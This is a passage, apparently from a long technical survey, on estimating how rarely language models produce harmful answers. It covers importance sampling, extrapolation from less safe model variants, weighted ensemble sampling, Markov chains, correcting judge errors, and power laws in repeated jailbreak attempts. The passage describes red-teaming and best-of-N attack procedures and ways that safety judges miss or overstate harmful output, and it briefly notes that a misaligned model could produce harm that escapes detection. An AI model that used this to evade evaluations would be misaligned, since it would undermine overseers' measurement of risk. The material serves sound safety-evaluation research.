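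The second is switching, where the shifted model writes the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. Because the target writes the later tokens, they don't affect the weight. If the shifted model writes only "Take", the weight is 0.03/0.8 = 0.0375 however long the answer is. Switching suits refusals, since a model usually refuses in its first few words. It should help less with behaviour that depends on what the model writes later.

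The size of the shift, the target's share of the blend and the switching point all have to be chosen. Angell and colleagues do this with the cross-entropy method. They draw outputs using randomly chosen settings, judge them, and give each candidate proposal model φ a score:

score(φ) = −(1/k) × Σ w(oᵢ) × B(oᵢ) × log Q_φ(oᵢ | x)

A low score means the candidate gives high probability to the harmful outputs that the target is most likely to produce. The same outputs can be used to score every candidate, because scoring takes only one forward pass per output. Angell and colleagues ran this search on 10% of their queries and used the best-scoring settings for all queries. In a test with 500 outputs per query, the chosen proposal model had a lower error than the alternatives for all five target models. But the search can't correct for a kind of harmful output that no candidate produces.

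The main test used the same 313 harmful queries and five models as the repeated-sampling experiment. For each query, the researchers compared an estimate from 1,000 outputs of the proposal model with a count from 10,000 outputs of the target model, and the two figures roughly agreed in most cases. They report that importance sampling matched the large counts with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. These figures exclude the outputs used to choose the proposal model, which are shared across all the queries.

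They also tested sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) on two of the models, using 20 harmless but leading queries for each trait. One query was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait in both models.

The reference counts are too small to check the lowest estimates. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 outputs contain one hit on average, so the reference itself has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out every query with a reference count of zero, about 73% of the queries for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo. The comparison therefore doesn't test an estimate such as 5 × 10⁻¹². If the proposal model missed the target's most likely kind of harmful answer to that query, the true probability could be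 thousands of times higher. The estimate can also be too high, because a harmless output that the judge marks as harmful may carry a large weight.

### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed a method that avoids weights. Logit path extrapolation starts with the target and a less safe variant of it, and blends their raw token scores (logits) at every step:

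blended score = α × target's score + (1 − α) × variant's score

The blend is the target at α = 1 and the variant at α = 0. If the target gives "Sorry", "Take" and "Well" probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, and the variant gives them 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, then the blend at α = 0.5 gives "Take" a probability of about 0.28.

Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so they measure the rate where compliance is common and extend the line to the target at α = 1. The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, with 10 outputs per step, until the blend complies at least half the time. It then raises α again, with up to 100 outputs per step, and stops at the first step with no compliant output. If fewer than two steps have any compliant outputs, the method returns a default of 10⁻⁶.

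Extending the line magnifies small errors in the measured rates. Suppose a blend complies in 30 of 100 outputs at α = 0.5 and in 3 of 100 at α = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold per 0.1, so the line reaches 3 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 1. If the second count had been 6 by chance, the estimate would have been 9.6 × 10⁻⁵, 32 times higher. Measuring at more values of α makes the line more reliable, but the values nearest the target, which matter most, produce the fewest compliant outputs.

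The test used Qwen 3 4B and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Pernice and Aranguri kept the requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 outputs. They then measured how well each method separated the two groups by AUROC, the chance that a request the model complied with at least once gets a higher estimate than one it never complied with. Logit path extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than counting to reach the same AUROC.

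This saving applies to ranking requests by risk. The estimated probabilities could still be much too high or too low, because multiplying them all by 1,000 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Pernice and Aranguri plot some extrapolated rates beside the rates from 100,000 outputs, but they don't report how far off the extrapolated rates typically are. The ranking can still help a tester decide which requests to sample more.

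The method also beat importance sampling, but only a basic version that sampled directly from the less safe variant, with no mixing, switching or tuning. This therefore doesn't show that extrapolation is better than the method of Angell and colleagues.

Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere. It would fail, for example, if some harmful answers were no more common in the variant than in the target. If these answers had a probability of 10⁻⁶ at every α, while the line for the other harmful answers fell to 10⁻⁸ at α = 1, the estimate would be about 100 times too low, and the measured points would not show the error.

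The method needs only a pass or fail for each run, so the behaviour can be anything a tester can check automatically. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to a whole red-teaming procedure with many turns, where importance weights could become very uneven.

### Copying promising partial answers

Weighted ensemble sampling, which researchers developed in the 1990s to simulate proteins, needs no second model. Liu and colleagues applied it to language models in October 2026. The target writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the partial answers, copies some in the small groups and removes some from the large ones. Each partial answer has a weight, and the weights always sum to one.

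For example, the method might have four partial answers to the padlock query, each with a weight of 0.25. At the first pause, three are the beginnings of refusals and one reads "Take a tension". The method puts the refusals in one group, with a total weight of 0.75, and the instructions in another, with a weight of 0.25. It then gives each group two places.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
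| Refusals | 3 answers × 0.25 = 0.75 | 2 answers × 0.375 = 0.75 |
| Instructions | 1 answer × 0.25 = 0.25 | 2 copies × 0.125 = 0.25 |

The two refusals that continue are drawn at random from the three, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. The target then extends all four answers, and the two copies can diverge. The estimate is the total weight of the final answers that show the behaviour. If one copy turns into full instructions and no other answer does, the estimate is 0.125.

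Copying doesn't bias the estimate. If "Take a tension" leads to full instructions 60% of the time, it contributes 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on average before copying, and its two copies together contribute 2 × 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.15. Thinning also preserves the average, although it can remove a promising answer by chance. If one of the three refusals was about to turn into instructions, there is a 44% chance that neither draw selects it.

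Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method groups partial answers, but poor grouping makes it unreliable. The judge's score measures how harmful the text already is, and two openings that both look harmless can have very different chances of turning harmful. The best versions of their method therefore group partial answers by the target's internal values at first and switch to the judge's score later.

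They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating how often it would continue a particular opening with toxic text. A million ordinary outputs gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method had 14,336 outputs per run, and the results cover 40 runs. The gain is the variance of counting divided by the method's variance, for the same number of outputs.

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Error of the mean | Gain |
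|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values, then judge's score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2% | 2.16 |
| Judge's score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.7% | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.8% | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' code | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.7% | about 0.6 |

Liu and colleagues don't give a gain for the last row, which comes from applying their formula to the standard deviation.

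The 4.2% is the error of the average over all the runs. A single run is typically off by about 160% of the true value, so the method is only about twice as efficient as counting. The 4.2% is also partly luck, because with this much variation an average of 40 runs would usually be off by about 25%. The reference value is itself uncertain by about 28%, because it is based on only about 13 hits.

The method avoids most of the uninformative estimates of zero. Counting toxic stories among 14,336 ordinary outputs would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time, whereas the best version of the method did so in 2.9% of runs.

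Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on StrongREJECT requests, with five runs of 1,024 outputs each. Of three categories of request, the method helped only with the rarest, which had a reference probability of 0.25%. Single runs for that category varied by about 27% of the reference, while counting with the same budget would vary by about 62%. For the other two categories, with reference probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, single runs varied by about 20%, and counting would vary by about 19% and 16%. The mean estimates were off by 14% and 16% for these two categories and by 26% for the rarest.

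Estimates from Angell and colleagues' code had errors of 31%, 44% and 129% on the same three categories, but this was not a good test of importance sampling because the proposal model hadn't made harmful answers more common in the first two. It gave them in 2.3% and 1.9% of its outputs, less often than the target did. Liu and colleagues ran the code with its default settings, and choosing the proposal model used 768 of the 1,024 outputs.

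Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes after the run. All its answers come from the target, and their final weights stay valid under any definition, so a tester can get an unbiased estimate by judging the saved answers again under the new definition. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Reusing the old samples gave an error of 1.2% with one version of weighted ensemble sampling and 58% with Angell and colleagues' code. A proposal model chosen for the old definition rarely produces the newly included outputs, just as the one in the padlock example rarely produced stories.

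### Rewriting one answer many times

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a different method, borrowed from physics. It starts with one complete answer. At each step, it cuts the current answer at a random point, has the target model rewrite everything after the cut, and either accepts the new version or keeps the old one. The resulting sequence of answers is a Markov chain, meaning each answer depends only on the one before it.

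The decision depends on a numerical score for the behaviour. For answers of fixed length, the probability of accepting the new version is:

min(1, exp(b × (new score − old score)))

The bias b sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. With b = 0.5, the method always accepts a higher score, and it accepts a fall from 12 to 8 with probability e⁻², or about 14%. After enough steps, the chain visits each answer in proportion to P(o | x) × exp(b × score). The target model generates every new ending, so its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance probability, and the tester needs only the text.

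The last stage converts these biased samples into probabilities for the target. A chain with bias b over-represents each answer by a factor of exp(b × score) times an unknown constant. Chains with similar biases visit overlapping ranges of scores, and the constants can be worked out by comparing the chains where they overlap. A standard procedure, MBAR, solves for all the constants together and combines the chains into one estimate.

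Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Each output continued a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. The question was how often the result would be very hard to read according to the automated readability index:

4.71 × (characters/words) + 0.5 × (words/sentences) − 21.43

Dorman and colleagues compared the chains with counting over 4.2 million ordinary outputs, using about 400 million tokens for each method. The chains could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than counting could, and gave much narrower relative intervals for the rarest scores. Some of those estimates still changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long. They conclude that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

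Some of the stories that the formula rated hardest to read were ones that a person would not find hard. In one, the rhinoceros had a friend whose name began "Trurururu", and the model kept repeating the syllable, which the index counts as a very long word.

The same example shows how a chain can get stuck. Once it reaches such an extreme answer, almost every rewrite scores lower, so the method keeps rejecting them. The beginning of an answer also rarely changes, because cutting the answer near its start discards nearly all the text that gave it the high score. This would be a problem for refusals, where the first few words often decide the outcome.

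The method needs a score that can rise gradually, so it doesn't work directly with a yes-or-no behaviour indicator. If every refusal scores 0, the score can't guide the chain towards one refusal over another. Dorman and colleagues suggest guiding the chain with a related quantity, such as the number of suspicious words, while still counting occurrences of the behaviour itself. They haven't tested this on harmful answers.

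### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Access needed | Bias | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from both models, and the target's weights to build the proposal model | None, if the proposal model can produce every relevant output | A few outputs carry most of the weight, or two proposal models disagree |
| Logit path extrapolation | Token scores from the target and a less safe variant | Unknown, since it depends on the straight line | The points curve, or few of them have hits |
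| Weighted ensemble | Ability to continue partial answers, and internal values for the best results | None | Runs differ widely, or many give zero |
| Markov chain | Ability to continue partial answers, and a graded score | Shrinks as the chains get longer | Chains disagree, get stuck or don't overlap |

Dorman and colleagues use the Gelman–Rubin statistic to check whether chains disagree. It compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and they discard chains when it reaches 1.1. A run can show none of the warning signs in the table because it has missed the most important outputs.

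The reported savings aren't comparable across methods because they measure different things. The 10-to-20-fold figure concerns agreement with counts from 10,000 outputs, the 30-fold figure concerns ranking, and the twofold figure concerns variance between runs. The methods also don't share a benchmark. Liu and colleagues took only a selection of requests from the set that Angell and colleagues used. They also reused Dorman and colleagues' rhinoceros opening, but with a larger model and a test for toxicity instead of readability. None of these studies runs all four methods on the same queries.

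Outside testers of some commercial models can't see token probabilities or make the model continue a partial answer, so they can only sample answers and count how many show the undesired behaviour. Developers have the access that all four methods need, and they usually also have less safe versions of their models.

A developer can check a method by comparing its estimates with direct counts for queries with probabilities around 10⁻³, where 100,000 outputs give about 100 hits. For much rarer behaviour, the best available check is whether methods with different weaknesses agree. For example, a weighted ensemble run might find a kind of harmful answer that the proposal model never gives. Without such a check, a very low estimate depends heavily on the proposal model. If 10,000 ordinary outputs contain no hits and importance sampling gives 10⁻⁷, the count shows only that the probability is below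 about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate is 3,000 times lower than that bound, and trusting that lower figure means assuming that the proposal model covers all the likely ways the target could show the behaviour.

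## Errors made by the judge

Whether testers count outputs or reweight them, they need a judge to decide which outputs show the behaviour. The judge can flag an output that doesn't show the behaviour (a false positive) or miss one that does. Both errors are defined relative to a behaviour indicator B, so the tester has to choose B before measuring them.

### Why false alarms dominate when the behaviour is rare

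Let s be the share of true cases that the judge flags, and f the share of all other outputs that it flags by mistake. A sampled output shows the behaviour with probability p, and the judge then flags it with probability s. With probability 1 − p the output doesn't show the behaviour, and the judge flags it with probability f. The observed rate of flagged outputs is therefore:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

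Suppose that further training has lowered the padlock query's elicitation probability to 10⁻⁵, and that the judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.001. A million outputs would give roughly these results:

| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10 | 9 |
| Everything else | 999,990 | 1,000 |

About 99% of the flagged outputs are false alarms, so the raw estimate of 0.00101 is about 100 times too high. Drawing more outputs narrows the interval around this estimate but doesn't correct the error. If the judge caught 50% of true cases instead of 90%, the estimate would fall by only 0.4%, while halving the false-positive rate f would nearly halve it.

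*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that may break the site's rules. If 0.1% of views go to posts that do break the rules and f is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged views are false alarms. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping s above a minimum.

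The raw rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the true failure rate at which the two kinds of error cancel, which in this notation is p = f/(f + 1 − s). For the padlock judge this is about 1%. The judge would overstate the failure rate of a model that fails less often than that and understate the rate of one that fails more often, so the two models would look more alike than they are.

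Measured false-positive rates vary widely. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions, and the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged ranged from 3% to 90% depending on the model. Plain refusals are much easier to judge, and the judge's false-positive rate in the experiment with 10,000 outputs per query may have been no more than about 2 in 100,000. But for a query with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, even that rate would produce about twice as many false alarms as true cases.

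### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A tester who knows s and f can solve the equation for p:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that it fails when s = f, because the judge is then as likely to flag a response without the behaviour as one with it, so its flags carry no information about p.

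For the padlock query, the correction gives exactly 10⁻⁵ if the tester uses the true values of q, s and f. But if the tester believes f is 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the correction gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 12 times the true value. If the tester believes f is 0.0011, the result is negative.

A tester normally estimates f by having people label a sample of outputs. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, which in this notation is:

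Var = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled outputs without and with the behaviour. Uncertainty about s hardly matters when p is small, because the last term contains p². Only more human labels can shrink the middle term. With 10,000 labelled harmless outputs, the standard error of f is about 0.0003, or 32 times p. With ten million, the corrected estimate would still have a relative error of about 110%, however many more outputs the judge labelled. If people had read ten million random outputs, they could count the roughly 100 true cases among them, with an error of 10%. In general, the corrected estimate is more accurate than a count of the human labels only when f is somewhat smaller than p.

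Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that another method, prediction-powered inference, has a lower variance. It subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and human labels from the judge's raw rate. But for a very rare behaviour, that difference consists almost entirely of false alarms, so the uncertainty about f remains. A tuned version gives the judge's labels less weight when they are uninformative. In the padlock example, the best weight is below 1%, so the result is practically the human count.

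Antibody surveys early in the COVID-19 pandemic had the same difficulty. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the Rogan–Gladen estimator often gives estimates below zero and treats the test's accuracy as known. In Santa Clara County, California, researchers estimated, after correction, that 1.2% of people had antibodies, but the test's false-positive rate could have been anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the probability that a positive result was correct could therefore have had almost any value.

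Testers also can't safely reuse a judge's error rates on one model's answers for another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. For one judge, s − f was 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. In one comparison, applying one model's rates to both made the less accurate model appear better, with an interval that excluded a tie.

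*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the safety limit instead of the estimate. If the limit on p is α, the flagged rate must stay below f + (s − f)α. For α = 10⁻⁵, the padlock judge's limit would be 0.001009, which the tester would have to distinguish from the 0.001 that false alarms alone produce. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within set boundaries. Because its judge flags too much, its main results are the violations that a program can verify and the uncorrected total, and it uses the corrected figure only to check how much judge error might matter.

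### Checking every flagged output

For a rare behaviour, having people read everything the judge flags usually works better. In the padlock example, they would read about 1,009 outputs and confirm nine. The estimate would then be 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 10% too low instead of 100 times too high, and the tester wouldn't need to know f.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared a StrongREJECT judge with human labellers on 6,642 outputs from jailbreak attacks on four open models. The judge had scored all of these outputs above 0.5, but the labellers found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round). Angell and colleagues used a judge from the same project with much the same threshold. The 22% may not hold for ordinary queries, because attacks often produce garbled text, and one of them drew up to 10,000 outputs per query and kept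 whichever a judge rated most harmful. That procedure selects for the judge's mistakes as well as for harmful answers.

The readers have to be very accurate too. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 false alarms, they would add ten false cases to the nine real ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a recheck of 90 labels matched the originals 95% of the time, so having a second reader check each confirmed case seems worthwhile.

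Readers and the judge must also apply the same definition of the behaviour. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted a false claim for models to repeat and counted a judge's flag as an apparent false positive if the answer had avoided that claim. Reviewers read 25 of these flags and found no real false positives. In 22 cases the judge had correctly found a different error, two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. By the rule of three, up to 12% of such flags could still be false positives.

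Reading only the flagged outputs won't uncover cases the judge missed, so the confirmed rate estimates s × p, a lower bound on p. Checking unflagged outputs helps little when the behaviour is rare. If people read 3,000 of them and find nothing, up to 0.1% of unflagged outputs could still show the behaviour, which is 100 times the padlock query's true probability. A tester can instead measure s on known examples, perhaps from a less safe variant of the model, but the judge may miss more of the target model's harmful answers than it misses among those examples.

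### When the judge reports zero

A judge that misses most cases can make a common problem look absent. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In June 2026 they compared the agent's automated quality check with people's reading of the transcripts. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged no conversations, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Some of those defects may have come from the same conversation, but when two people separately labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine.

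The language model acting as judge had noticed many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. Its scoring form had no category for such defects, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". None of the notes affected the final check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The value of s therefore depends on the whole testing system, including the form and the software that reads it.

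No correction can recover p from a flagged rate of zero, because the Rogan–Gladen formula then gives zero or a negative number. When some outputs are flagged, the correction can be large. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a flagged rate of 10%, with s around 0.2 and no false alarms, would mean that half of the conversations had defects.

Missed cases also weaken the rule of three. If the judge flags none of n outputs, the tester can conclude that s × p is below about 3/n, so p is below about 3/(s × n). For 10,000 outputs, the bound is 0.03% with a perfect judge but 0.15% with s = 0.2. If s is unknown, there is no useful bound on p.

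Some judges miss cases because they refuse to judge harmful text. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one of the three, Fanar, missed cases outnumbered false alarms 14 to one in one setting and 20 to one in another. Its safety filter often blocked it from judging the violations. A tester who counts such refusals as "not harmful" will underestimate p. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could also produce harmful outputs that escape detection.

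### Three evaluators, three success rates

In an October 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 7B answered 50 unchanged requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one successful answer depended on what the evaluator counted as success.

| Evaluator | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | No listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | Risk score above 0.5 | 80% |
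| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | Not a refusal, and specific and convincing enough | 50% |

The keyword check passed some incoherent answers because they contained no refusal phrase. It did even worse on another test in the study, in which the researchers translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The keyword check put the success rate of these attacks at 96%, while Qwen3 put it at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

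The classifier didn't always report a higher success rate than Qwen3. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier reported 0% and Qwen3 reported 37%. This disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, since they may be measuring different things. When the researchers informally checked by hand the repeated requests that Qwen3 had counted as successes, they mostly agreed with it, but nobody has formally measured Qwen3's error rates on this task.

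None of these rates is an elicitation probability. A rate of 50% means that 25 of the 50 requests each had at least one successful answer in 100. Between 25 and 2,500 of the 5,000 answers could have been successful, so the average probability of success per answer could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing different kinds of success rate to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

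Taking the best of many answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of f = 1% per answer would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 answers each, even if the model never showed the undesired behaviour. With 100 answers, f = 0.7% would be enough to reach 50%.

### False alarms with large weights

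In importance sampling, an ordinary refusal usually has a weight above 1, because the target model is more likely than the proposal model to produce it. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal among 500 outputs, the estimate rises by more than 1/500, or 0.002.

Suppose that the padlock query's proposal model gives instructions 60% of the time and refuses otherwise, while the target gives instructions with probability 10⁻⁵.

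| | Instructions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number in 500 outputs | 300 | 200 |
| Average weight | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 |
| Amount one flagged output adds | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 |

One false alarm adds about 500 times as much to the estimate as all 300 sets of instructions together. With f = 0.001, about 82% of runs contain no false alarm and give an estimate near 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is nearly right. The other 18% give an estimate of at least about 0.005. The estimate averages 0.00101 over many runs, the same as from counting, because importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the rate at which the judge flags outputs, not of p.

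A tester can usually find such a false alarm by reading the flagged outputs with the largest weights first. Pinterest uses a similar check, sending experts the flagged posts that most affect an estimate. But a large weight isn't a reason to discard an output unread, since the output may be a real harmful answer of a kind the proposal model rarely gives.

False alarms can also distort the choice of proposal model. In Angell and colleagues' search, flagged outputs with large weights count most, so one wrongly flagged refusal could steer the search towards a proposal model that refuses.

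*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests its importance-sampling method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. In one group, the event is the presence of particular tokens, which a program can check without error. This separates the estimator's errors from the judge's, but measuring how often a model gives useful instructions still requires a judge.

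## Differences between queries and the effect of repeated attempts

An elicitation probability describes a single attempt, but people often repeat a request after a refusal. Suppose someone sends a query with elicitation probability p a total of k times. Each attempt misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p. The attempts are independent, so all k miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one hit is:

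1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For the padlock query, with p = 0.03, the chance of drawing the behaviour at least once passes 50% at the 23rd attempt and 95% at the 99th. When p is small, this chance passes 50% after about 0.7/p attempts and 95% after about 3/p, so a query with p = 10⁻⁶ needs about 700,000 attempts to reach a 50% chance.

The formula assumes that each attempt starts a new conversation. If the user asks again in the same chat, the earlier refusal becomes part of the query, and p may change. The formula also counts a single undesired answer as a success, although a user who can't tell correct instructions from wrong ones may not know which answer to trust.

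### Why an average can hide the risk

If 100 queries all have p = 0.01, each has a 63% chance of drawing the behaviour at least once in 100 attempts, so about 63 of them will do so. If instead one query has p = 1 and the other 99 have p = 0, only that one will ever draw the behaviour, however many attempts the tester makes. The average probability is 1% in both sets, so a tester who samples one answer per query can't expect to tell them apart.

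The difference arises because each query counts only once, however many of its attempts draw the behaviour. For queries with an average probability m, the share that draw the behaviour at least once in k attempts ranges from m, when some queries always draw it and the others never do, to 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, when all the queries have the same probability.

These limits can be far apart. In Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, Claude Opus 5 failed to refuse in 11% of runs. Based on that average alone, the share of requests that the model would fail to refuse at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from 11% to 69%.

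### How a power law arises

For a single query, the chance of still having no hit falls exponentially with the number of attempts, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Researchers have often found that the average over many queries falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by differences in p between queries.

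After k attempts, most queries with an elicitation probability well above 1/k have produced the behaviour at least once, and most with a probability well below 1/k have not. The share of queries that have not produced it therefore depends on how many have probabilities near or below 1/k. If that number shrinks gradually as k grows, so does the share, even though each query's own chance of not having produced the behaviour falls exponentially with k.

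The exact condition concerns f(p), the density of elicitation probabilities across queries. Near zero, it must behave like a power of p:

f(p) ≈ C × pᵃ⁻¹

Here C and a are positive constants. A smaller a means that more of the queries are crowded near zero. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation of what follows. The share of queries without a hit after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ:

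M(k) = ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp

When k is large, only small values of p contribute much, and for these (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵖᵏ. Substituting z = pk, so that p = z/k and dp = dz/k, gives:

M(k) ≈ ∫ e⁻ᶻ × C × (z/k)ᵃ⁻¹ dz/k = C × Γ(a) × k⁻ᵃ

The gamma function, Γ(a), is the integral of zᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᶻ from zero to infinity. It doesn't depend on k, so the share without a hit falls as k⁻ᵃ, a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law for large k, the density must have this form near zero.

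The next table compares three large sets of queries, all with an average probability of 1%. The second set has a = 0.5.

| Probabilities in the set | No hit after 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| Spread out, with many near zero | 57% | 22% | 7% |
| 1% of queries at p = 1, the rest at 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

In the second set, making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of queries without a hit to about a third. With a = 0.3, the same increase would only halve that share.

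A spread of probabilities isn't enough to produce a power law. If p is spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.5, for example, no query has a probability near zero, and the decline eventually becomes exponential.

### Evidence from mathematics problems and harmful requests

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed two sets of data. In the first, seven models from Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. The fitted exponent a ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest.

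The second concerns harmful answers to 159 requests from HarmBench. Six commercial models followed power laws, with exponents from 0.26 to 0.49. The seventh, Llama 3 8B, did not. It gave a harmful answer to every request within the 10,000-attempt limit, so there were no requests with a near-zero chance of success per attempt to slow the rise in the average success rate.

In the harmful-answer data, each attempt also made random changes to the request's text, so the probability describes a randomly altered request rather than one fixed query. The attempts weren't strictly independent, because the original experiment drew them in batches of 60 and stopped after the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and consider the effect minor. They suspect it explains why two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less well here than on the mathematics problems.

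They also plotted each query separately and found the expected exponential decline. This check could hardly have failed, because their estimate for each query uses only the total number of hits and ignores their order. The estimate would give a nearly exponential curve even if the hits had come in clusters.

The proof applies when almost every query has succeeded at least once, and some of the data are far from that point. The fitted curve for the smallest Pythia model gives an average success rate of only about 26% after 10,000 attempts. Also, a finite set of queries can't follow a power law forever. Eventually only the query with the lowest probability matters, and the decline becomes exponential or, if that probability is zero, stops.

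An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024), shows that two different causes could explain the same average curve. Levi fitted success rates on mathematics and coding problems well both by assuming that problems differ in difficulty and by assuming that repeated attempts at a problem are correlated, so each new attempt counts for less. For fresh samples from a fixed query, differences in difficulty are the more plausible explanation, because the software draws each output independently.

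Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear partly because researchers choose test problems with a range of difficulty. They also suggest that researchers may pay more attention to data with a striking pattern. Ordinary traffic could have a different spread of probabilities, so an exponent from HarmBench may not apply to it.

### Searching for queries that can fail

The same spread affects how testers should search for queries that draw the undesired behaviour. A query with elicitation probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to draw it for the first time. When a is 1 or less, the average of 1/p across queries is infinite, and a tester who repeats each query until it draws the behaviour will eventually use most of their attempts on a few queries with very low p.

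Meir and colleagues prove that it is best to try every query once, set aside those that produced a hit, and repeat with the rest. This order finds the most distinct successes for a given number of attempts, however much the queries' probabilities vary. A failed attempt is a sign that the query has a low probability, so it is better to try a query with fewer failures next. The advantage holds with an imperfect judge, as long as the judge flags true cases more often than other outputs.

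The experiments covered coding, mathematics and reasoning, not harmful answers. The method also isn't designed to measure p. Testing of each query stops at its first hit, so simple estimates of the query's probability are too high on average, as with PassUntil.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

If a tester knows how probabilities are spread across queries, a few attempts at each query may be enough to predict the result of many. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a Beta–Binomial model. They assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to:

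pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Near zero, the second factor is close to 1, so the density has the form that produces a power law with exponent a. The tester makes n attempts at each query and counts the hits. Averaging the binomial distribution over all possible values of p gives the chance of h hits:

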